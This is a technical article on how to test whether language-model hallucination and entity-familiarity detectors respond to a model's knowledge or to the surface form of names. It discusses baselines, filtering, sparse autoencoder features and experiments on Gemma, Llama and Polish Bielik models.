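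These scores are comparable to those of contest winners. The SemEval-2024 winner had an accuracy of 0.975, and the classifier scored 0.941 and 0.997 on two sets from that contest. The COLING-2025 winner scored 0.831, and the classifier scored 0.854 and 0.951. The comparison is loose because the winners' scores cover the whole contests, not just scientific texts.

The researchers easily found the main cue once they looked at single features. Abstracts written by people kept the line breaks of their source files, while those written by language models were single blocks of text. In one set, checking only for a double space classified 99% of the abstracts correctly. Similarly, a name copied from a registry may contain an unusual space or accented character that a program that invents names never produces. This is one reason to include spaces and punctuation in the letter baseline.

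Some models cannot use line breaks as a cue. After training, RoBERTa, whose tokenizer preserves them, scored 0.995 to 0.997 on the abstracts, while DeBERTa, whose tokenizer discards them, scored 0.687 to 0.773. A tester should therefore also train a baseline on the tokens that the tested model receives.

Models that can detect a cue may still ignore it. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written abstracts human-style line breaks and spacing, one public detector reversed 42% to 58% more of its correct decisions than after a control edit. The scores of another detector, RADAR, changed by almost nothing on average. Across the ten sets, the first detector relied more on formatting where the 27 features worked better (a rank correlation of 0.94). A high baseline is thus a good warning, but the tester has to check separately whether each model uses the cue.

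### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Researchers face a related problem when they use probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. A model may be good at science and bad at history, so a probe can do well just by recognising the subject. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) proposes a way to measure how well correctness can be predicted from the question alone.

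They first ask a model many questions and record which answers are right. They then train two classifiers to predict this. One receives the model's activations, s, just before it answers. The other receives numbers, s′, from sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters that has processed the question but has no connection to the model. If A is the AUROC and φ and φ′ are the two classifiers, then:

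AQE = A(φ′(s′))

contribution of the model's own knowledge ≈ A(φ(s)) − AQE

AQE stands for Approximate Question-side Effect. The subtraction gives the marginal contribution of a second source of information, or how much a score rises when that source is added to the first.

The table gives results for two Llama 3 models on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and for the smaller model on Explain, which asks for longer explanations. "Separate" means the training and test questions came from different subject areas, or domains.

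| Questions | Model | Domains | Encoder (AQE) | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 8B | shared | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel | 8B | separate | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| ParaRel | 70B | shared | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| ParaRel | 70B | separate | 0.533 | 0.687 | 0.154 |
| Explain | 8B | shared | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain | 8B | separate | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

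On ParaRel with shared domains, an encoder with no information about the 8B model performed almost as well as the probe inside it. Part of the reason is the answer key, which accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A classifier can learn that answers to questions about people's fields are often marked wrong, which has little to do with the facts stored in the model.

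With separate domains, the encoder's score fell much further than the probe's. Seo and colleagues think the gap between their scores grew because the probe draws more on the model's own knowledge once the shortcuts are gone. On Explain, however, the gap shrank by more than half, which they attribute to probes generalising poorly to long answers.

AQE predicts a model's errors, while a name-only baseline predicts whether an entity exists, which does not depend on the model. But a researcher who subtracts this baseline from a probe's score makes the same assumptions as Seo and colleagues.

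### Whether the subtraction is valid

The formula adds the contributions of the question and the model, but AUROC values generally aren't additive. Raising a score from 0.83 to 0.89 takes more information than raising it from 0.50 to 0.56, because fewer errors remain to correct.

A different calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the question and the model provide independent cues, each normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers. With z as in the formula for d′, the AUROC of the two cues combined follows:

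z(both)² = z(question)² + z(model)²

For ParaRel with shared domains, z(0.888) is about 1.21 and z(0.826) is about 0.94, so z(model) = √(1.21² − 0.94²), or about 0.77. The model's cue alone would have an AUROC of about 0.78. With separate domains, the same calculation gives 0.69. The model's contribution therefore shrank by this calculation when the domains were separate, although it roughly doubled by subtraction. This calculation isn't reliable either, because it assumes the cues are independent and they probably aren't. Subtraction can't determine how much of a probe's score comes from the model's knowledge.

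A more direct method is to train one classifier on the encoder's output and another on that output plus the model's activations. If the second predicts held-out items better, the activations contain useful information that the encoder's output lacks. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues for comparing probes with what someone could learn without looking inside the model, including the answer's text and the task's difficulty.

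Seo and colleagues also assume that sBERT is too small to hold much factual knowledge. But even a small encoder may have learned which names are famous, since famous names occur often in almost any large collection of text. Models also tend to know more about famous people, so the encoder could predict a model's success from fame, and the subtraction would wrongly discount some of what the model knows.

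*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct better than Llama3-70B itself did. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared probes trained on each of three models' own activations with probes trained on other models' activations. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage in predicting whether it would answer correctly. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe could use one model's knowledge to predict another's success.

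Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, each model's own activations now predicted its success better than the best probe of another model's activations, closing about 5% of the gap between that probe and a perfect score. Mathematics questions showed no advantage. The comparison disadvantages the outside probe, because any sign that the model it reads will succeed now leads it to the wrong prediction about the other model. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but the result is reasonable evidence that activations contain some knowledge specific to the model.

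A small encoder can also cause the opposite error. If it misses cues in the question that a larger model uses, the subtraction counts the effect of those cues as the larger model's knowledge.

The tester can check whether fame is inflating the encoder's baseline by comparing famous and obscure real names separately with the invented ones. If the encoder scores 0.80 with famous names but 0.52 with obscure ones, it is probably recognising fame. If it scores about 0.80 with both, the invented names probably contain surface cues that distinguish them from real names.

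### When the baseline beats chance

The best response is usually to rematch the names. The classifier's weights show which features to match more closely, and the tester can replace the invented names that the classifier identifies most easily. For differences in spacing or character style, the tester only needs to apply the same clean-up to both groups. In the machine-text audit, this kind of clean-up made training harder but more useful. On other collections without the formatting cue, detectors trained on the cleaned abstracts scored 0.652, while those trained on the originals scored 0.333, the same as a program that always gives the same answer.

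If no better names are available, the tester can reweight the existing ones. Let p be the baseline's held-out probability that a name is real. Giving each real name a weight of 1 − p and each invented name a weight of p makes the most easily identified names count least. The price is a smaller effective sample:

effective number = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose 90 of 100 real names have a p of 0.9 and the other ten have a p of 0.1. Their weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the effective number is 18² / 9, or 36.

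Reweighting fails when the baseline is nearly perfect, because then almost every name has a weight near zero. Voznyuk and Grabovoy saw this when using a similar method to train detectors. On one set of abstracts, the surface features predicted the labels so accurately that the detector learned nothing and gave every text the same label. On three sets where the features were less predictive, reweighting slightly improved performance on other collections.

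Reporting results by stratum keeps all the names. The tester divides them into thirds by baseline score and calculates d′ in each. Within a third, real and invented names look about equally real, so their form helps the model less. If d′ is 1.8 overall but near 0 in every third, the model was probably relying on form. Each third needs enough real and invented names, which is again impossible if the baseline is nearly perfect. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) similarly reported separate results for an easy and a difficult part of a set of medical sentences.

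### Filtering out easy items

Another option is to delete the items that a baseline classifies correctly. A common method is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a set of puzzles about the meaning of pronouns. It has four steps:

1. Turn every item into a list of numbers with a text encoder.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random part of the data, and have each classify the items it did not train on.
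3. For each item, calculate the share of these classifications that were correct.
4. Remove up to 500 of the items with the highest shares, provided they are above 75%, and start again with the rest.

The method can discard most of a dataset. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) reports that it cut WinoGrande from about 44,000 items to 12,282. Filtered sets are also harder. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), the best score fell by 30 points on a set of sentence pairs and by 20 on ImageNet, a set of images. But a lower score doesn't prove that the filter removed only items with surface cues, since it may also have removed items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

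Removing the same number of items at random provides a control for filtering out surface cues. Brown and colleagues deleted 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written filters aimed at its cues. One model's score without the videos fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its advantage from seeing them grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Random removal left the advantage at 12.4, so the gain depended on which questions were removed. But the filters also changed the content of the test, removing 86% of one kind of direction question and 2% of another.

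A filter can create a new cue by removing too much. Suppose that 60 of 100 real villages end in "-bury", compared with 40 of 100 invented ones. A classifier that calls every "-bury" name real and every other name invented gets 60 right in each group. Deleting all the correctly classified names would leave 40 real villages without "-bury" and 40 invented ones with it, so the ending would now identify every invented name. Deleting only 20 of them from each group would leave both groups with 40 names that have the ending and 40 that don't. This is why AFLite removes items in batches and retrains its classifiers each time. In a matched test, the tester should delete whole pairs so that the remaining names stay matched.

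A filter can also leave in cues that its classifier doesn't detect. The image captions in LAION-MI were chosen with a classifier so that their source would be hard to tell on average. Das and colleagues still found a few characters that appeared only or mostly in the members' captions, because the other captions had passed through a translation program. These characters were rare, but a classifier that looked for them could identify some members with great confidence. Different classifiers can also flag different items as easy. Brown and colleagues' two baselines selected largely different questions for removal.

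*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raises the concern that a filter based on one model may not be fair to every tested model. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that balancing too little leaves misleading cues, while balancing too much discards meaningful information. For entities, the risk of discarding meaningful information is greatest where parts of the name convey real knowledge, as with diseases. Filtering therefore makes most sense as a last step after rematching, followed by a new baseline of a different kind.

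### When the baseline is at chance

A score near 0.5 shows only that one classifier found no cue in the information it received. Emelyanov and colleagues considered LAION-MI mostly free of cues because their image classifier found only 1.1% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is about what guessing gives. Das and colleagues had found 8.9% of the members at the same rate by using the captions. Similarly, a name-only baseline can't detect a cue that depends on how the name fits the question, so the tester should also train a classifier on the full questions.

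The classifier also draws on much less knowledge than the tested model. A letter-based classifier trained on a few hundred names cannot learn that "phantasmus" suggests a phantom, while a model trained on billions of words might make that connection. A phonotactic score computed from a full registry and a text encoder both add some outside knowledge, but far less than a large model has.

Small sets make the baseline less certain. With 100 real and 100 invented names, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.04, so a measured baseline of 0.50 is compatible with a true value of 0.58. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is about 0.013. The larger set also gives the classifier more training examples, so it is more likely to detect any cue that exists.

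## Testing whether a detector responds to knowledge or to form

A detector can beat a name-only baseline and still respond partly to form, because the baseline covers only the cues its classifier could learn. Experiments in which knowledge and form predict different results provide stronger evidence. They matter most for a set of features in Google's Gemma 2 models that appear to mark whether the model knows an entity. Ferrando and colleagues described these features in 2024, and later studies of detectors often build on them.

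### Features for known and unknown entities

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that seems to carry a particular meaning. To find features, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the activation vector, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. For any one token, most of the aⱼ are zero.

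The researchers took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and sorted them by whether the model could recall facts about them. They then checked which features were active at the last token of each name:

separation score = share of known entities that activate the feature − share of unknown entities that activate it

If a feature is active for 80% of known players and 5% of unknown ones, its score for players is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. To score features for unknown entities, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They wanted features that work for every type of entity, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. The best feature for known entities and the best one for unknown entities both came from the model's middle layers.

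Both groups contained only real entities, so the features can't be responding to patterns peculiar to invented names. But the names of known and unknown cities may differ in spelling or length, and the researchers did not match them on either.

They then added a feature's direction to the activations while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost every question. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one case the model invented facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. These additions were about twice as large as the activations themselves, so they are weak evidence of what the features do at their normal strength. In a better test, they edited the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell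 sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Steering a feature shows how it affects the answer, but not what activates it. A feature that was active for every odd-looking name could cause refusals equally well, and a good detector may have no effect on the answer. In the same 2B model, Galeone and colleagues found a different feature that was active for 88% of their invented entities and none of the real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused.

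### Michael Joordan and the new songs

"Michael Jordan" activates the known-entity feature, and "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity feature. The second activation may occur because the model doesn't know anyone called Joordan, or because the double "o" looks wrong in English. A human reader would probably guess that the name is a misspelling, and if so, a feature that tracked knowledge of the person should arguably still treat him as known.

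The invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" are more informative examples. They activate the unknown-entity feature although their words are all spelled normally, so spelling can't explain the result. However, "turquoise submarine" is a less common phrase than the real Beatles title, "Yellow Submarine". These are also only a few chosen examples. A longer list, which the researchers made with a language model, includes obviously invented names such as "Quixium alloy" and "the Glibberthorn plant".

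The researchers also checked 283 songs released after August 2024, which they give as the models' knowledge cutoff. Songwriters chose these titles, so the titles should resemble those of older songs.

| Share of the new titles that activate | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| the known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |

The unknown-entity feature was active far more often even though the song titles are genuine, which suggests that it responds to knowledge rather than form. But an unknown-entity feature that tracked knowledge perfectly would have been active for all the songs, and in Gemma 2 2B at least 41% of the titles activated neither feature. The check also didn't compare these songs with older ones in a similar style that the models know, so the feature could be responding to changing fashions in song titles.

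Ferrando and colleagues also considered whether the features simply track how predictable each token is. Famous names are easy to complete, so their last tokens tend to be predictable. Across a large sample of web text, the correlation between a feature's activity and the token's probability was between 0 and 0.07. A feature that is rarely active can't correlate strongly with token probability, so even a small correlation can reflect a large difference in predictability. The known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on 0.6% of tokens and had a correlation of 0.067. If it were simply on or off, the tokens that activate it would be almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The unknown-entity feature had a correlation of almost zero, so predictability explains it poorly.

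How predictable a name is depends on both what the model knows and how the name is spelled. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* uses token probability to estimate how familiar a name is. In statements about where cities are, the average probability was about 0.02 for made-up names and between 0.14 and 0.25 for real and fictional ones. A low probability could mean that the model has never seen the name or that the name contains unusual letter sequences.

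### Famous, obscure and invented Polish names

Brzezinka's July 2026 study of the Polish Bielik models gives the clearest estimate of how much form might contribute. It compares three groups of 42 athletes: famous ones such as Robert Lewandowski, obscure real ones from lower leagues, and invented ones with names like "Roman Lewandowicz". A detector that responds only to knowledge should separate famous athletes from obscure ones, but not obscure athletes from invented ones.

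The study asks "Who is X? Answer in one sentence" in Polish and measures how concentrated the model's activity is at the last token of the question. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in one layer, then:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

IPR = Σ pᵢ²

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If a layer has four neurons with shares pᵢ of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, its inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 0.52 and its entropy is 0.94. If all four shares are 0.25, the IPR is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. The measure is based on the idea that recalling something known activates a few neurons strongly, while making something up spreads the activity more widely. Neither formula requires training on labelled names.

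The table gives the AUROC of whichever measure and layer worked best, along with the AUROC from counting the tokens in each name.

| | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Famous vs invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0.946 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.994 | 0.741 | 0.984 |
| Bielik 7B | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.957 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.971 | 0.806 | 0.972 |
| Token count, 1.5B and 4.5B | 0.694 | 0.515 | 0.681 |
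| Token count, 7B and 11B | 0.518 | 0.638 | 0.612 |

Brzezinka concludes that the measure mainly reflects familiarity, since it separates famous from obscure names almost perfectly even when none of the names are invented. In the 7B and 11B models, token count does no better than guessing on this comparison, so length can't explain the result. Spelling might explain a little of it, because the study's name-only baseline uses only the number of tokens, not the letters.

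Obscure and invented athletes should be about equally unknown to the models, yet the measure separates them at 0.699 to 0.824. Brzezinka treats this as an upper bound on how much of the famous-versus-invented result comes from form. The contribution from form could be lower if the models know something about the obscure athletes.

But the bound isn't strict, because invented names may differ more from famous names than from obscure ones. Under the smaller models' tokenizer, token count separates invented names from famous ones at 0.681 but from obscure ones at only 0.515. Length would therefore help a detector that used it more in the comparison with famous names. The bound also applies only to this measure. Trained probes separated obscure from invented athletes at 0.819 to 0.913.

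The scores also don't show which group looked more familiar to the model. Brzezinka reports the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so 0.8 could mean that the invented athletes looked more familiar than the obscure ones. Brzezinka also sampled five answers about each athlete and measured how much their meaning varied. In all four models, the answers varied less for invented athletes than for obscure ones, which suggests this is possible. The name "Roman Lewandowicz" may be close enough to Lewandowski to lead a model to similar answers each time. In that case the measure would be responding to a resemblance to famous names, not to oddness.

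A model can also recognize a name without knowing facts about the person. Under a strict standard, the 1.5B model answered correctly all five times for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the 11B model did so for 19. Under a more lenient standard, the counts were six and 33. Yet a probe separated famous from invented athletes at 0.991 in the 1.5B model. Among the famous athletes, neither the measure nor a probe reliably predicted which answers would be wrong. A detector can therefore pass every test of whether it relies on form and still miss most made-up details about people the model has heard of.

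### Controls with random labels

A study that tries dozens of layers and reports the best one will find some separation by luck. To estimate how much, Brzezinka shuffled the labels of the famous and invented athletes 10,000 times and chose the best layer and measure again after each shuffle. The average AUROC with shuffled labels was about 0.65, and 5% of the shuffles exceeded a threshold of 0.701 to 0.715, depending on the model. For trained probes, the thresholds were 0.721 to 0.742.

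Similar thresholds should apply to the comparison of obscure and invented athletes, because the groups are the same size. The 1.5B model's score of 0.699 is within the range that chance can produce, and the 4.5B model's 0.741 is only slightly above it. The evidence for a real difference comes mainly from the 7B and 11B models, but name length may explain part of their higher scores. They share a tokenizer that splits invented names into more tokens than obscure ones, and token count alone reaches 0.638.

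Shuffling the labels can't rule out that a detector responds to the form of the names. It breaks the labels' link to spelling as well as to the model's knowledge, so a detector based entirely on spelling would also beat the shuffled-label threshold. Training the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights would be a useful additional control. That copy receives the same tokens but contains no learned knowledge, so any separation must come from the names.

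### Designs in which knowledge and form disagree

Four kinds of experiment can distinguish the two explanations more directly. The table shows the results to expect from each experiment if a detector responds only to knowledge, and if it responds only to form.

| Design | Knowledge | Form | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross known and unknown entities with ordinary and odd names | Score depends on whether the model knows the entity | Score depends on how the name looks | In part, for refusals |
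| Keep the name and change the knowledge | Score rises for the names the model has learned about | Score stays the same | Yes, mostly with other measures |
| Keep the knowledge and change the name | Score stays the same if the model still recognises the entity | Score changes | Single examples and a related task |
| Test on a new type of entity | Score carries over | Score carries over only if the new names share the same cues | Yes |

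### Crossing knowledge with the look of the name

The crossed design needs four groups of entities. The tester tests the model to determine which entities it knows, as when building a matched set. The unknown groups should include both obscure real entities and invented ones. The scores below are illustrative, and higher values mean that the detector treats the entity as known.

| Detector | Known, ordinary name | Known, odd name | Unknown, ordinary name | Unknown, odd name |
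|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Form only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Some of each | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

For the last detector, known entities average 0.8 and unknown ones 0.3, so the effect of knowledge is 0.5. Ordinary names average 0.65 and odd ones 0.45, so the effect of form is 0.2. This design gives both effects, which a single AUROC does not.

A probe trained only on entities like France and Karvistan may learn to detect either knowledge or form, because both predict the same label for every example. Testing the probe on entities like Vanuatu and the Treaty of Valmora, which have the same kind of contrast as inverted pairs, would show which it learned. Its AUROC would be near 1 if it learned to detect knowledge and near 0 if it learned to detect form.

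Galeone and colleagues' harder questions come closest to this design because they cover all four groups. Gemma 2 2B refused none of the real questions, whether or not the name sounded odd. Its refusal rate was 27 percentage points higher for obviously invented names than for subtler ones. With 30 questions in each group, the true gap could be from about 5 to 48 points. Form may therefore matter mostly when the model lacks knowledge of the entity. But the two invented groups contain different kinds of question, and the researchers tested their detectors on another set in which all the invented names were obvious. Nobody seems to have measured a detector's scores in all four groups.

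Srinivas and colleagues reduced the influence of form by giving each invented name a background similar to that of a real one. Their probes exceeded 0.90 in Pythia models with more than two billion parameters and did worse in smaller ones. Larger models knowing more entities would explain this trend, but larger models also give a probe more numbers to work with and may represent spelling better, so the trend doesn't establish whether the probes respond to knowledge or to form.

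### Keeping the name and changing the knowledge

Testing the same names under both conditions removes most problems with matching, because their form stays the same. One way is to run the names through models trained before and after the entities appeared. The 283 new songs provide half of such an experiment, and running the same titles through a later model that had learned about the songs would complete it.

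Brzezinka's follow-up study made this kind of comparison with models before and after extra training on Polish text. It used 1,200 real Polish people and cities, from obscure to famous, and 240 invented ones. For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the most famous entities from the invented ones, then checked whether the probe's score rose with the number of views of each real entity's Wikipedia page.

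| Model | Correlation before Polish training | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| 12B, based on Mistral-NeMo | 0.102 | 0.277 |
| 8B, based on Llama 3.1 | 0.193 | 0.359 |

The names and tokenizers were the same before and after the extra training, so a detector that relied only on the names should not have changed. The training could also have taught the models more about Polish spelling, but that would mainly help separate real names from invented ones. It would raise the correlation with fame only if famous names are spelled differently from obscure ones.

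In the same study, probes on Gemma-4 and Qwen3 separated real from invented names, but their scores hardly rose with fame (correlations of at most 0.11). A probe that relied on the form of the names would produce this pattern. The models might also recognise that the entities exist without having learned much more about the famous ones, but this seems less likely for models that had little Polish training.

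Researchers can also create the knowledge by training a model on documents about an invented entity. If a detector responds to knowledge, its score should rise for that name and stay low for other invented names. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* reports a version of this experiment that used questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?" in place of a detector score. Because the training also made undocumented names seem more real to the model, a tester would have to subtract the rise for those names. If the score rose from 0.25 to 0.95 for documented names and from 0.10 to 0.60 for others, the rises would be 0.70 and 0.50, so only 0.20 would be specific to the documented names.

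The researchers also tested the model's internal states with probes trained to recognise true statements. Before the training, the probes rated statements that real entities exist as 30 percentage points more likely to be true than similar statements about made-up ones. Afterwards the difference was 10 points. It narrowed mostly because scores for real entities fell, whereas the model's answers changed mainly because it accepted more made-up entities as real. A detector's scores and a model's answers can therefore shift for different reasons after the same training.

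Less damaging training methods make the experiment easier to interpret. The researchers trained the original base model on the documents, then added the weight changes to the chat model. In Qwen3-14B, this raised belief in the documented entities to 98%. The gap between real and made-up entities was 70 points, more than twice what remained after training the chat model directly. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, with a prompt before each document stating its fact. The model kept most of its ability to distinguish real from made-up entities, and researchers can change what it believes by editing the prompt. But the information comes from the prompt, so this is a poor substitute for recall.

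Documents about an entity also repeat its name many times. If a detector's score rises after the model has been given these documents, the detector may be responding to the familiar name rather than the facts. A control group of invented names that appear equally often in uninformative lists would separate these possibilities.

The cleanest approach is to train a model from scratch and choose at random which names it learns about, which a tester can't do with real villages. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes small models trained on the biographies of half of 20,000 imaginary people with random names. Both halves' names came from the same distribution, so form could not systematically separate known people from unknown ones. Some hallucination detectors still performed well, which shows that detection does not have to depend on form. The models were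 small and everything they knew about these people came from templates, so the result may not carry over fully to large commercial models.

### Keeping the knowledge and changing the name

Misspelling a known name changes its form, but it can also stop the model from recognising the person. Ferrando and colleagues' "Michael Joordan" result is hard to interpret because they do not report whether the model could still answer questions about him. A fair test would make the same kind of spelling change to known and unknown names, then ask factual questions using the new spellings. If the unknown-entity feature was active while the model still gave the right facts about a misspelled player, the feature would be responding to spelling. If the model could no longer give those facts, the feature would be correctly marking the player as unknown.

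Different scripts raise the same issue on a larger scale. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belong to the same person. They wrote both names in either the Latin alphabet or Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. When the question was in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of 601 matching pairs in Latin script but only 8.5% of the same pairs in Devanagari.

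The model had more information than these answers suggest. Gopal and colleagues trained a probe on names in Latin script and tested it on Devanagari, where its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs) was 92.5%. Making the model more likely to answer yes was enough to raise the model's own balanced accuracy from 52.5% to 87.9%. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from the model answering no too often, though its ability to rank matching pairs above non-matching ones also fell slightly.

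This study also shows that a simple baseline can match a probe's score without explaining how the probe works. A classifier that used five measures of how similar the two names looked scored 93.3%, about the same as the probe. When many of the non-matching pairs were replaced with pairs whose names looked more alike, the classifier fell to 79.6%, while the probe scored 90.8%. The first comparison could not show what the probe was using, because spelling similarity usually indicated whether the two names had the same identity.

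The model's tokenizer splits Devanagari names into about three times as many tokens as Latin ones. Automatically converting the Devanagari names to Latin letters reduced their average length from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, but did not reliably improve recognition. The conversions matched the usual Latin spelling at most 4.5% of the time, and substituting the usual spelling did help. Changing the script therefore also changes how familiar the string is, and a detector of familiarity could reasonably respond to that. The study measures identity judgments, so the same experiment is still needed with a detector for known entities.

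### New types of entity and new questions

A detector that learned quirks of one list should fail on other kinds of entity. Brzezinka trained probes on one type of Polish entity and tested them on another. Probes transferred between athletes, writers and musicians with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.998. Some probes trained on cities did much worse on people, with one falling to 0.637.

Much of the trouble came from how the questions were worded. Questions about cities began with "What is" and questions about people with "Who is". When Brzezinka used "What do you know about" for both, a probe trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities in every model. Probes trained on cities still scored only 0.816 to 0.978 on writers, and the study does not establish why.

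Good transfer is only limited evidence against form, because the invented names of all four types came from the same project and follow Polish rules of word formation, so they could share the same flaws. A better test would be to train a probe only on famous and obscure real entities, so that it could not learn how invented names look, and then apply it to obscure and invented ones. If it rated the obscure and invented entities about equally, that would support the view that it responds to knowledge.

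Changing the question's language tests whether the detector depends on wording. In Brzezinka's follow-up, probes trained on Polish questions kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC on English questions about the same entities, and the same held for probes trained on English and tested on Polish. But those names had appeared in the training data. With new names, probes on the Bielik models kept 98% to 100%, while probes on the two Gemma-4 models kept 74% to 93%. Part of the Gemma probes' success therefore seems to have depended on the particular names in the training set.

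### Detectors that learn the wrong pattern

General hallucination detectors often fail such tests. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined methods that use a model's internal activity to detect unsupported statements. In the RAGTruth benchmark, annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama-2-7B's responses when it turned structured data into text, but in only about half of its answers and summaries. A rule that labelled every response to the structured-data task as a hallucination had an AUROC of 0.712, while the published detectors scored between 0.704 and 0.746.

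ReDeEP, the best of these detectors, scored only 0.395 to 0.636 within the individual tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues also found that a simple probe could identify the structured-data task perfectly from the model's activations. A detector trained on the whole benchmark could therefore learn to recognise the task and ignore whether the response was true. When the researchers trained a probe on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, another set of questions, its AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.514.

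The same thing could happen in a fabricated-entity test if most of the known entities were cities and most of the unknown ones were athletes. Balancing the entity types across the two groups avoids this. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules and simple probes, and testing it on a different dataset from the one used for training or tuning. They also suggest studying narrower problems, such as whether a model knows a given entity.

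Even a detector that works for unfamiliar names can fail when a name suggests an answer. In a further experiment with their imaginary people, Wang and colleagues linked surnames to facts such as a person's city of birth. The surname determined the fact with probability ρ, and otherwise the fact was random. As ρ rose towards 0.9, all the detectors, including probes, became much worse. Models the researchers had trained to say "I don't know" also refused less often when asked about unknown people, and larger models did no better.

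Part of this failure is unavoidable. When ρ is 0.9, a guess at an unknown person's city based on their surname is right at least nine times in ten. The model has no information about which guesses are wrong, so no detector could find it in the activations. A detector could still recognise that the model never learned about the person. A tester should therefore score detectors separately on whether the entity is known and on whether the answer is correct.

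Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in existing models. They grouped factual questions by how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear together in Wikipedia articles. Where this association was strongest, the models were more confident and most detectors did barely better than chance. These questions may also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the surname experiment. With invented people, a tester can easily check for this risk by including names that strongly suggest a nationality or profession alongside names that don't, and seeing whether the detector misses more of the first kind.
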